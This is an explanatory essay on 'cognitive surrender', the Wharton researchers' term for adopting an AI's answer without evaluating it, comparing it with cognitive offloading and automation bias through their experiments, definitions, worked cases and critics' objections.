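# Cognitive surrender compared with cognitive offloading and automation bias

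## The Wharton paper and the psychology behind it

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as one's own without critically evaluating it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, then both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, gave the phrase this meaning in January 2026. Psychologists already had terms for two related behaviours. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

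Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people who consult a chatbot often stop reasoning and adopt its answer, right or wrong. They think neither cognitive offloading nor automation bias fully covers this, and they propose adding AI to a standard psychological account of thinking as a third system, alongside intuition and deliberation. In their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who asked a chatbot for help usually gave its answer even when the researchers had set the chatbot to be wrong.

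### Authors, dates and present status

Nave is an associate professor of marketing at Wharton, and Shaw was a postdoctoral researcher there when the two discussed the work in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* Shaw has since become an assistant professor in the business school at King's College London.

The idea came partly from teaching. On a 7 April call that he and Nave held with the news service The Capitol Forum, Shaw recalled how students' emails had lost their errors and their personality, until writing to a student felt like writing to a chatbot (*Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026). The paper's title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Shaw and Nave deliberately replaced Kahneman's comma with an em dash because many readers now take that mark as a sign of machine-written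 text.

Shaw and Nave posted *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* on SSRN, a repository where researchers share work before journal publication, dated 11 January 2026. It is also on PsyArXiv, a similar server for psychology. The paper appears to still be a preprint. Shaw's Wharton School page, which includes a news item from mid-November 2026, lists it without a journal but names the journals for several of Shaw's other recent articles. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and have made the materials public.

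Some accounts date the paper to June 2026. That date comes from press coverage, such as The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, published on 20 June, although that article dates the study to January. The general press was already using the phrase in April. Kyle Orland of the technology site Ars Technica wrote about it on 3 April in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, and PsyPost published *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* on 30 April.

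Other researchers were quicker to adopt the term. By March, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) had applied it to software teams that lose their grasp of their own code as they accept what an AI writes. That paper treats offloading as a rational choice made for productivity, but it allows that surrender can be intentional too, which blurs the line between them a little. In September, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) used the term to discuss people who credit AI systems with more ability than the systems have. It adds the fair caution that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's humanlike manner causes anyone to surrender.

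The term "cognitive surrender" predates the Wharton paper. According to Gizmodo's *'Cognitive Surrender' Is a New and Useful Term*, the theologian Peter Berger used it in the 1990s to mean something closer to giving up faith in God to escape the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. The two uses have little in common beyond the idea of a mind giving way.

### Dual-process theory

Shaw and Nave want to extend dual-process theory, a family of theories developed over about half a century that share the idea that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and it feels effortless. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave gave the examples of adding two plus two and seeing an angry face, where the answer comes immediately. System 2 is slow and deliberate. Nave's example was multiplying 1,347 by 12. Most adults can do it, but not while working on another task of the same kind, and many would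 rather not do it at all. Nave suggested that an offer of $100 would probably persuade them.

Money would not help much if the difficulty were only one of ability. On the dual-process account, many errors happen because a person already has an answer from System 1 that feels good enough, and so never starts to deliberate. In Jonathan Evans's 2006 version of the theory, people default to the quick answer and use analytic reasoning, or System 2, only when they detect a conflict or feel unsure. They may then keep the first answer or replace it.

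Nave named three things that can trigger System 2: a strong enough incentive, a suspicion that the first answer is inadequate, and a lack of confidence in it. People also differ in how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure by questionnaire. In 2009, Keith Stanovich similarly divided the slow side of the mind into the raw capacity to work a problem through and the disposition to do so. Shaw and Nave measured an aspect of each, giving their participants a short need-for-cognition questionnaire and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

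Shaw and Nave concede that the two-system picture is "simplistic and not immune to criticism". They cite critics such as Keren and Schul (2009) and Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), who question whether thinking divides neatly into two kinds.

Shaw and Nave object instead that every version of dual-process theory places all the thinking inside one person's head. A chatbot does not fit easily into that account. Typing a question into it takes about as little effort as an intuition, but the answer looks like the product of analysis, so it has some of the character of both systems, as Nave said on the call. Shaw and Nave call this outside reasoning System 3 and the expanded theory Tri-System Theory.

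In the paper, System 3 is the reasoning that the AI does, in computers outside the human nervous system. Summaries often get this slightly wrong by describing System 3 as something the human mind does. Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the theory adds "a third mode of human cognition", and The Next Web calls System 3 a mode in which the mind outsources its work. Cognitive surrender is only one way a person can respond to the AI's output. They might also use it in their own deliberation, or notice that it contradicts a first hunch and think again.

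### The Cognitive Reflection Test

To study this in a laboratory, Shaw and Nave needed questions on which the two systems give different answers. They took them from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its best-known item is this problem: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Nearly everyone immediately thinks of 10 cents, because 110 cents splits naturally into 100 and 10. That answer is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat, at a dollar more, would cost 110 cents, and the two together would cost 120. If the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, and together they cost 2x + 100. That total has to equal 110, so x is 5. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs 105.

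Gizmodo works through another item of the same type. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes and all 100 work at the same time. The pattern in the numbers suggests 100 minutes.

Both problems require only simple arithmetic, but people get them wrong because the first answer that comes to mind feels complete. Shaw said on the call that in studies without AI, participants typically get about half of such items right, and those who miss generally give the tempting answer. The test is informative because an answer of 10 cents gives a researcher a fair idea of how the participant reached it.

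The same features make the CRT a good test of whether people check what an AI tells them. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the two prices in a few seconds, with no special knowledge. Accepting the wrong answer therefore suggests that the person did not check it, or did not check it properly. Accepting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis would be weaker evidence of this, because a layperson might have no way to test the answer to a hard medical question, and relying on a better-informed source is often sensible.

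Each item also has one known right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so the researchers could script the chatbot's replies in advance and make its errors plausible. Participants would easily notice an arbitrary error, such as a price of 73 cents for the ball.

I would not lean too hard on the ease of checking, though.

A person who expects a chatbot to get simple sums right may reasonably think that checking isn't worth even a few seconds, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". The CRT also covers a narrow kind of thinking. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it leaves out moral judgment and most everyday decisions, where there may be no single right answer.

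### Following and overriding

The experiments used seven CRT items, which Shaw and Nave adapted from an earlier set by Manfredi and Nave (2022). Participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list. Those with access to AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Shaw said it would answer normally if they asked about unrelated topics, such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. Hidden instructions determined its reply only when they asked about the test problem.

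A trial is one participant's attempt at one question. On an accurate trial, the instructions made the chatbot give the right answer. On a faulty trial, they made it give the tempting wrong answer, confidently and with a short explanation. The type of trial was random for each question, and participants did not know that the replies were rigged. A trial counts as accurate or faulty whether or not the participant opened the chat window, so some people went through faulty trials without seeing the bad advice.

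A participant follows the AI if they consult it and then give its answer as their own, and overrides it if they consult it and then give a different answer. (Older dual-process writing usually uses "override" differently, to mean that System 2 corrects System 1.) Suppose the chatbot answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem on a faulty trial. A participant who then typed 10 would have followed it, and one who typed the correct answer, 5, would have overridden it. Typing 20 would also count as an override, even though it is wrong. A participant who never asked the chatbot about the problem did neither.

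Both words describe what a person typed after consulting the chatbot, but not what the person was thinking. The participant who typed 10 may have decided to hand over a bit of arithmetic, as they would with a calculator, and happened to get a wrong answer. That sounds like cognitive offloading. A researcher who studies pilots and their instruments would see a textbook case of automation bias, because the participant acted on an automated aid's wrong advice. Shaw and Nave would call it cognitive surrender. The participant typed the same answer in each description, which raises the question of whether the three terms name different things.

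## What the three terms mean

The same typed answer can fit all three terms because researchers defined them to study different things, without trying to keep the definitions from overlapping. Psychologists who work on cognitive offloading study how people use their surroundings to make thinking easier. The researchers who named automation bias wanted to explain the mistakes people, especially pilots, make when using automated aids. Shaw and Nave's work on cognitive surrender began with people using chatbots.

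### Cognitive offloading

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define cognitive offloading as "the use of physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" in order to reduce mental demand. Their examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Tilting your head counts, even though it involves no tool, because you no longer have to turn the image upright mentally. In the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Sam Gilbert gives the example of writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* lists other kinds of mental work that people offload besides memory, including perception, problem solving, mental arithmetic, navigation and spatial reasoning.

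The 2016 definition is broad. It requires only a physical action that changes the mental demands of a task and is meant to reduce them. The person does not have to understand the result, check it or keep thinking. Typing a question into a chatbot is a physical action, and copying out the reply takes less thought than solving the problem. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it.

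Shaw and Nave cite Risko and Gilbert but define offloading more narrowly, as strategically handing a discrete task to an external tool while one's own reasoning stays active. Risko and Gilbert's 2016 definition does not include the word "strategic", although later research gives some support for it. According to *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, many studies find that people decide strategically whether to offload, weighing several factors, including the drawbacks of offloading.

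Risko and Gilbert's explanation of offloading is metacognitive, meaning it concerns how people monitor and judge their own thinking. In their model, a person considers whether to do the work in their head or outside it, then picks a strategy and applies it. Offloading is an act, but it can become a habit with repetition, because how well it goes affects what the person tends to do next time.

A strategic choice about whether to offload can still be a poor one. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, point out that people make this choice by assessing their own abilities, and may assess them wrongly. They may write a list they do not need because they underrate their memory, or miss an appointment because they overrated it and set no reminder.

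Some researchers who study AI use "cognitive offloading" more broadly. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* distinguishes offloading memory from offloading judgment in AI-assisted decisions. On Shaw and Nave's account, handing over the judgment itself may well count as surrender rather than offloading.

### Automation bias

In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using an automated system's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for staying watchful and working through the information oneself. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that there is a problem if the system signals one and no problem if it doesn't. Each half of this rule can lead to a different kind of error.

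Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, divides the errors that come from automation bias into omission and commission errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it.

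Skitka's team gave students a simplified flight display with several gauges and an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. If a gauge moved into its red zone and the aid didn't announce it, a student who did nothing made an omission error. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, avoided this error because it showed that the student had noticed something. A student made a commission error by following a recommendation that the gauges contradicted.

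People also miss gauge readings when they have no aid, so an omission is evidence of automation bias only if the aid made it more likely. Commission errors don't raise the same difficulty, because they involve following an aid's advice.

The chatbot in the Wharton experiments could cause commission errors but was unlikely to cause omission errors, because it answered questions and did not monitor for problems. In other settings, a chatbot could cause an omission error if, for example, someone asked it to list the risky clauses in a contract and overlooked one because the chatbot left it out.

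Researchers have used "automation bias" for both the tendency to rely on a decision aid and the errors that follow. Skitka treats the bias as a cause of the errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, likewise describes the bias as producing omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. If the bias is a cause, a person using a perfect aid could have it and never make a mistake. But researchers would have trouble detecting it, because they usually find automation bias by looking for errors.

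Skitka also asked how commission errors happen. People might act on the aid's advice before looking at anything else, which she calls a "short-circuited analysis". Or they might look at the other information, see that it disagrees with the aid, and discount it. The second involves much more thought than the first.

### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Cognitive surrender, unlike the two older terms, comes with a theory about what the person relies on. Shaw and Nave call this System 3 and describe it as external, automated, data-driven and dynamic.

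Because it is external, people cannot inspect its reasoning by introspection, as they sometimes can when their own hunch feels shaky. It is automated because statistical, rule-based or generative algorithms do the reasoning. It is data-driven because its output depends on training data and feedback, including any gaps and biases in them. It is dynamic because it responds to people and its surroundings in real time.

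A pocket calculator is not System 3, at least if a tool needs all four properties. It is external and automated, and it responds when someone presses a key, but it has not learned from data. Shaw and Nave use the calculator as their standard example of offloading and contrast it with surrender to an AI. That contrast changes both the tool and how the person uses it. A cleaner one would compare two people using the same chatbot, one for help with a step and the other for the whole answer.

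Older cockpit aids are harder to classify. Shaw and Nave count rule-based algorithms as "automated", but a warning system with fixed rules has no training data. Whether a pilot could surrender to one, in their sense, depends on how strictly they intend the four properties to apply.

Shaw and Nave also suggest that a well-trained System 3 can be neutral, nonpartisan and free of emotion. On a call with The Capitol Forum, the host, Teddy Downey, asked how anyone could know when a system was well trained. Nave conceded that no one could, and added that human minds are biased too. Shaw said they were describing what the technology could become, not ChatGPT or any other current product. The concept of cognitive surrender does not depend on this claim, because a person can accept a biased system's answer as uncritically as a neutral one's.

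Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as a "behavioral and motivational tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to System 3's output. They expect it especially when the output is fluent, confident, or easy to get.

The paper's wording varies on how little checking counts as cognitive surrender. In the abstract, people adopt the output with "minimal scrutiny", but in the table of routes they accept it "without verification". Someone who checks carelessly could therefore fit the first description but not the second.

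It is also unclear whether people must be unaware that they are surrendering, but the most consistent reading is that they often are and do not have to be. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that with a calculator human reasoning "stays in charge", whereas in surrender the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". As a definition, that would exclude anyone who knowingly lets a chatbot decide. But Shaw told PsyPost only that people "often" slip into surrender without realising it. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave spoke of people who might want to surrender and accept responsibility for doing so, and said that policy should not interfere with them.

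### Six routes to an answer

Shaw and Nave list six routes a person can take from a problem to a response. The table below gives the steps they specify for each route, with the bat-and-ball problem added as an illustration.

| Route | Steps | An example with the bat and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Problem → System 1 → response | 10 cents comes to mind and the person types it. |
| Deliberation | Problem → System 1 → conflict or uncertainty → System 2 → response | The person doubts 10 cents, adds up the prices and works out 5. |
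| Cognitive offloading | Problem → System 1 or 2 → System 3 assists → System 1 or 2 → response | The person sets up the problem, asks the chatbot for help with one step and fits the result into their own reasoning. |
| Cognitive surrender | Problem → System 1, briefly → System 3 → System 1, optionally → response | The person glances at the problem, asks the chatbot and gives its answer. |
| Recursive or hybrid routes | Various, with loops and corrections | The person asks the chatbot, tests its answer and then adopts or overrides it. |
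| Autopilot | Problem → System 3 → response | An AI assistant fills in the answer before the person has read the question. |

Intuition and deliberation come straight from dual-process theory and need no AI. The other four bring in System 3.

The hybrid category covers several different processes. A person may check an answer before adopting it, override it, or accept it and then invent reasons for it. The category also includes a much slower process, in which repeated contact with AI changes a person's intuitions so that a different answer comes to mind first. A single experimental session could not easily capture this slower change.

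Autopilot differs from surrender only in that the person does no thinking of their own, even briefly. In practice the two would be hard to tell apart. Someone who types a question into a chat window has usually read enough of it to decide to ask, which puts them on the surrender route. Pasting in a whole page of questions unread comes closer to autopilot, although the person still has to decide to paste it.

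The same tool can be used for cognitive offloading or cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave's own examples show this, perhaps unintentionally. They introduce surrender with a list of habits that includes following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets, but later give GPS navigation as an example of offloading. Both can be right. A driver who follows the spoken directions while watching the road signs is offloading, while a driver who follows them into a lake, Nave's example on the Capitol Forum call, has surrendered.

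### Where offloading and surrender part

Offloading and surrender can differ before the AI gives its answer. In offloading, the person has thought about the problem and decided to get help. Shaw and Nave describe this in the notes to their diagram of the theory as System 2 delegating the work. In surrender, the person barely engages with the problem before turning to the AI.

System 3 then produces an answer. This step can be identical in both cases, since the chatbot may receive the same prompt and return the same reply.

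The more important difference is what the person does with the AI's answer. In offloading, the person uses System 2 to judge it. They might compare it with an estimate, test it against the wording of the problem or use it in a longer chain of reasoning. In surrender, the person may sense through System 1 that the answer sounds right, but they give it as their own without deliberating.

How carefully a person asks an AI a question doesn't determine how carefully they check the answer. Someone may think hard about how to phrase a question and then copy the reply without examining it. This starts like offloading but ends as surrender, which means accepting an answer without critical evaluation and so can only happen once there is an answer to evaluate. Someone else may ask out of habit but then check the reply line by line. They then either accept it, a hybrid route that Shaw and Nave call "verify-then-adopt",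 or override the AI.

In Shaw and Nave's table, offloading and surrender can follow the same sequence. Offloading can begin and end with either System 1 or System 2, while surrender begins with System 1 and may end with it. A path from the problem to System 1, then to System 3, back to System 1 and on to the response fits both. They differ in the accompanying description, where System 2 integrates the AI's contribution during offloading. To tell which route someone took, a researcher needs to know whether that person deliberated after seeing the AI's reply, which a typed answer does not record.

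People may also move gradually from offloading to surrender. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Shaw described someone who starts by delegating code to an AI and finds that it does the job well. The person then turns to it for questions about mental health, or for writing a book, without allowing for its lower accuracy there. In Shaw's account, the person extends trust that was reasonable for code to matters where they have not tested it, without ever deciding to stop thinking.

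### Tendency, state, route or pattern

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" for different kinds of thing. They formally define it as a tendency, but they also call it a disposition, a state, a route, a mechanism and a behavioural pattern. These descriptions are different claims and need different evidence.

A state or a route occurs on one occasion, so to show it researchers need evidence of what a person did between seeing the AI's reply and answering. They could time that interval, look for written working, or ask the person to think aloud or explain the answer afterwards. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, which would be evidence of this kind. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a fast answer may come from someone who is quick at arithmetic.

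A behavioural pattern is a regularity over many occasions. Researchers can establish it by varying whether the AI is right and counting how often people give its answer. This is much easier than finding out what someone was thinking. It is also useful to know, because an employer whose staff pass on wrong AI answers has a problem whatever the staff were thinking. But some people can produce this pattern by not checking the answers, and others by checking them badly.

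Showing that surrender is a tendency or disposition requires evidence from more than one occasion. If it is a trait that some people have more than others, the same people should surrender more on different days and on different kinds of task. One session with seven similar puzzles cannot establish that. Shaw and Nave may instead mean a tendency that most people share. Researchers would then need to find surrender across a wide range of people and tasks, but would not need to find stable differences between individuals.

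The formal definition also describes the tendency as "motivational" and includes deferring responsibility, and a count of answers measures neither. Showing that the tendency is motivational requires evidence about why people defer, such as whether they defer less when effort is better rewarded. To show that people defer responsibility, researchers could ask whether the person who gave a wrong answer or the AI is to blame for it.

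Shaw and Nave propose that System 3 displaces or suppresses System 2. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the AI. Someone who would have typed 10 cents anyway would not have deliberated, so the chatbot had no deliberation to displace. That person may still have accepted the chatbot's answer uncritically, which counts as surrender if the term only means uncritical acceptance.

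The term "cognitive surrender" is simplest, and easiest to compare with offloading, when it refers to a single act. A person can surrender once, at the end of a long day, without being generally inclined to do so.

### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational, because in areas such as risk assessment, probabilistic problems and problems with a lot of data, a statistically better system may do well enough that deferring to it is the best policy. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave said that surrendering to the AI makes sense if it is right, as it often is, because people get more done, faster.

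Suppose, for example, that a person working alone gets 50 out of 100 problems right and a chatbot gets 90 right. Accepting every chatbot answer unread raises the person's score from 50 to 90. Careful checking might catch some of the 10 remaining errors, but it takes time, and a poor checker might also replace some right answers with wrong ones. For low-stakes problems, accepting everything could easily be the sensible choice.

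If the person then moves to a kind of problem on which the chatbot gets only 30 right, the same policy gives them 30, which is worse than working alone. If they never check, they may not find out. Shaw told PsyPost that the key issue is calibration, by which he means knowing when AI is helping a person think and when it is thinking for them. He also said that surrender shifts agency to the AI even when it makes people faster and more accurate. Someone might care about that loss of agency even if every answer were right.

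Shaw considers it an open question when surrender is a good idea. He told Knowledge at Wharton that turning off thought can be good in many cases, but that he would not want it to happen in high-stakes settings such as education and health care. Education is a special case because a student's answer often matters little in itself. The teacher wants the student to do the thinking, so even a correct answer from a chatbot can defeat the purpose.

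A person who accepts an answer without evaluating it has therefore surrendered just as much if the answer is correct as if it is wrong. This is easy to forget because the word "surrender" suggests defeat.

### The terms side by side

The broad sense of offloading in this comparison is Risko and Gilbert's, and the narrow sense is the one Shaw and Nave use.

| | Cognitive offloading | Automation bias | Cognitive surrender |
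|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person hand over? | Some of the mental work of a task, such as remembering or arithmetic. | The work of looking for and weighing information. | The judgment itself, including whether the answer is right. |
| Does the person's own reasoning continue? | In the narrow sense, yes. The broad sense does not require it. | Sometimes. The person may not look at other information, or may look and discount it. | Hardly. The answer may feel right, but the person does not deliberate about it. |
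| Does the person choose to hand it over? | Usually, though they may misjudge whether they need to. | Not necessarily. The definition leaves this open. | Sometimes. Shaw and Nave think people often do not notice. |
| Must an error occur? | No. | Not for the tendency, but researchers usually detect it through omission and commission errors. | No. |
| Is it an act or a disposition? | An act, which can become a habit. | A tendency that shows itself in particular acts. | Shaw and Nave use the term for both. |

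Cognitive offloading is mainly about the work a person saves, automation bias about the information they neglect, and cognitive surrender about the judgment they give up. A person can show all three when asking a chatbot a single question.

### Four people and one wrong answer

Suppose Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan all use a chatbot on the bat-and-ball problem, and it gives each of them the wrong price for the ball, 10 cents instead of 5.

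Ann pastes in the problem, sees "10 cents" at the top of the reply and types 10 without reading the explanation. This is a clear case of cognitive surrender. It is also a commission error, because she followed an automated aid's wrong advice without checking it against the prices in the problem. It counts as offloading in the broad sense, because she used a physical action to save mental work, but not in the narrow sense, because her own reasoning played almost no part.

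If the chatbot had correctly said 5 cents and Ann had accepted the answer in the same way, she would still have surrendered, and still have offloaded in the broad sense, but she would not have made a commission error. Ann could also have surrendered knowingly, having decided beforehand that the chatbot was good at puzzles and that she would accept whatever it told her. Her choice would then be strategic, which sounds like offloading, but she would still have handed over the whole judgment. Such a case is hard to classify if "strategic" and "uncritical" are treated as opposites.

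Bill reads the explanation and checks that a bat at one dollar and a ball at 10 cents add up to $1.10. He concludes that the answer is right and types 10, but he has not checked the difference in price, which is only 90 cents. Like Ann, he has made a commission error. He has not surrendered if surrender means accepting an answer without verification, but he may have if it means accepting one with minimal scrutiny. Of Shaw and Nave's routes, his seems closest to verify-then-adopt, with a faulty verification.

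Suppose instead that Bill had checked properly, found that the prices came to $1.20, and concluded that the chatbot must know something he did not. Automation bias would describe him well, because he saw contrary information and discounted it, as Skitka describes. Surrender would fit less well. He deferred to the AI's judgment, as the formal definition requires, but Shaw and Nave say that people who surrender stop deliberating, and he did not.

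Carol makes the same check, gets $1.20, rejects the chatbot's answer and works out that the ball costs 5 cents. She has neither surrendered nor made a commission error. She may still have automation bias, since people with that tendency can resist it on a given occasion. Consulting the chatbot was an attempt at offloading in the broad sense, though it probably took her more effort than it saved. Shaw and Nave list overriding the AI as a hybrid route, but in their data they count someone like Carol as offloading.

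Dan works out himself that if the ball costs x cents, then 2x + 100 = 110. He asks the chatbot only to solve the equation. It replies that x is 10, and he types 10 without checking. He has offloaded in both senses, because he handed over a discrete piece of arithmetic and kept the rest of the problem. He has also made a commission error, which he could have caught by putting 10 back into his equation and getting 120 instead of 110.

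Shaw and Nave's account relies on two tests of surrender, whether the person stayed in charge of the problem and whether they critically evaluated the AI's answer. The tests agree in Ann's case and in Carol's, but not in Dan's. By the first test Dan has not surrendered, because he decided what needed solving and used the chatbot as he might have used a calculator. By the second he has, at least for that step, because he did not critically evaluate the answer it gave him. But few people check a calculator's arithmetic either, and it would be odd to say that they surrender to it every time they add up a bill.

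## Why the authors wanted a new term, and the objections

Shaw and Nave write that concepts such as offloading and automation bias cannot explain cognitive surrender "alone", so their claim allows for considerable overlap between the concepts. They argue for a new term by first describing a gap they see in dual-process theory, and then what they think each of the older terms leaves out.

### The case for a new term

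Dual-process theory assumes that all thinking happens inside one person's head, which Shaw and Nave call the "brain-bound cognition assumption". They argue that the theory so doesn't account for "dynamic delegation", in which a person decides on the spot whether to trust an AI's reasoning, override it or surrender to it. They also argue that treating AI as just another tool misses its effects on the user's own thinking, and cite research on endoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

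A dual-process theorist could accept all this and still argue that two systems are enough. An AI's answer would be one more thing a person reads, like a line in a textbook, and accepting it because it sounds right would be ordinary System 1 thinking. Shaw and Nave's own surrender route ends with System 1. The gap they describe is a good reason to study how people handle AI's answers, but a weaker reason to add a third system.

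They object to "offloading" because, to them, the word implies a strategy and someone supervising it. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that in surrender "the locus of control shifts from the person to System 3", and that this distinction had no name before their paper.

That is true only of offloading in the narrow sense, since Risko and Gilbert's broad sense already covers surrender, though without singling it out. The narrow sense is now spreading as if it were theirs. For example, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using generative AI for mathematics, credits them with it. A reader who started with that study would think the two terms differ more than they do under the 2016 definition.

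Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns particular errors, whereas they want a term for "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence". By this they mean relying on the AI for what to believe, to the point where the person stops deliberating.

They also mention other related concepts, including transactive memory (couples and teams rely on one another to remember different things) and the extended mind (the idea that a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's thinking). They say Tri-System Theory goes further because it models the choice to offload, trust or override. The comparisons in the main text are brief, and the longer discussion is in an online appendix.

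Nave also gave a practical reason for the term when he told Knowledge at Wharton that researchers need to define such tendencies now so that they can study them later. On the call with The Capitol Forum, he said the first step for policymakers was to recognise "that this is a thing". A name helps them do that even if the phenomenon is not new.

### Does automation bias cover only errors?

Shaw and Nave write that automation bias "focuses on specific errors of omission or commission". This matches how researchers usually detect automation bias, but Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition describes a way of deciding, whether or not it leads to an error.

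Automation bias most resembles cognitive surrender when people act on an aid's advice immediately, which Skitka calls "short-circuited analysis". Shaw and Nave similarly write that System 3 can "short-circuit the deliberative path".

Recent writers also describe automation bias as a way of making decisions that leads to errors, not only as the errors themselves. Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, calls it a mental shortcut that makes people less vigilant. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes users who give automated recommendations too much weight, check them less, and so adopt the system's errors.

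Usage varies, but Shaw and Nave are not alone in their reading. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a long-term study of people using diabetes technology, ties automation bias to decision errors and proposes a separate term, "cognitive disengagement", for when users interpret, check and question a system's output less than they used to, even when it is reliable and they are right to rely on it. They may just have got used to it. A word for this seems useful because a patient who has stopped interpreting their own readings may have a problem long before any reading is wrong.

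Under the 1996 definition of automation bias, however, surrender is in one respect the narrower idea, because it excludes people who weigh contrary information and then accept the machine's answer. Shaw and Nave mostly add claims about motivation and ownership. They say that people who surrender also hand over responsibility and may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. These claims could justify a new term, but they need their own evidence.

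### Deferring to a doctor

Four researchers with a rival theory, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), make the fullest published criticism in *Before You Think*. They praise the Wharton experiments but argue that cognitive surrender is only epistemic deference, accepting a claim because a trusted source says it, without working it out oneself. Philosophers have long studied this. Examples include a patient who accepts a diagnosis without following the reasoning, and a manager who adopts a colleague's plan because the colleague sounds sure and time is short.

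They predict that the Wharton results would "in all likelihood" look the same if a confident human gave the same answers as the chatbot. They add that if AI differs from a human adviser only in speed, scale or availability, the difference is one of degree, and psychologists don't need a new cognitive system to explain it.

Shaw and Nave had already answered a version of this criticism, which appeared five months after their paper. On the Capitol Forum call, host Teddy Downey asked whether people surrender to other people in the same way. Nave replied that AI is easy to use, always available and never tired, and said "find me a human like that". Shaw said that a doctor or lawyer is an expert in one field, whereas a person can consult AI about anything, with "orders of magnitude less" friction.

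These are the differences of degree the critics had in mind. They may matter a great deal in practice, since someone who can defer fifty times a day may lose skills that someone who sees a doctor twice a year keeps. But they don't show that anything different happens in the person's mind each time they defer.

Shaw gives a better answer in his interview with Wharton Executive Education. Human experts hedge, qualify and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to evaluate their advice. AI, he says, speaks confidently and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. This could explain why people might check a chatbot less than a doctor. One test would be a chatbot that hedged like a good doctor, which should produce less surrender. But that result would mean that the cause was the way the advice was given rather than the fact that it came from a machine, and the human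 adviser the critics imagine is also confident.

Shaw and Nave could also have replied that most patients cannot check a diagnosis, whereas almost anyone can check the price of the ball. Surrender could then mean deferring when checking would have been easy. The term would still not be specific to AI, since a student who copies a neighbour's answer to the same puzzle also skips an easy check.

The deference objection may also rule out too much. A pilot who trusts a warning system without looking at the gauges is deferring to it much as he might defer to a co-pilot, so by the same reasoning "automation bias" would be an unnecessary term too. Yet engineers and psychologists have found it useful to study deference to machines separately, so surrender may deserve its own name even though it is a kind of deference.

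Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that this probably reflects how people treat any authority. The Wharton questionnaire measured trust in AI specifically, so it would take a study that also measured trust in doctors to learn whether the same people defer readily to both.

One study the critics cite gives some reason to doubt their prediction that a human adviser would have produced the Wharton results. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that AI amplified people's biases significantly more than other people did, and the critics take the size of the effect to suggest "a different mechanism than deference". If AI can influence people in a way that other people don't, a human adviser might not have had the same effect. The study doesn't contradict the prediction, though, because it examined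 a feedback loop that changed people's own judgments, whereas the Wharton participants were deciding whether to use an answer in front of them. Comparing AI and human advisers tests the prediction directly, and at least one later experiment has done this.

### System 0 and AI that nobody consults

The critics' alternative is System 0, which Massimo Chiriatti, one of the four, introduced in 2021 and which all four have since developed together. They are therefore defending their own theory, and their comparisons tend to favour it. System 0 is AI that sorts and frames information before either System 1 or System 2 operates. Their standard example is the AI summary at the top of a Google search, which selects what is relevant before the user starts to think. They argue that such a system can become part of the user's mind through habitual and trusting use. A driver, for example, stops treating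 the route on the screen as a suggestion and sees it as the way there. They admit that much of today's AI does not meet this description. Where it does, they worry about "cognitive colonization", in which aims that a company has built into the system, such as keeping people engaged, become part of how users think.

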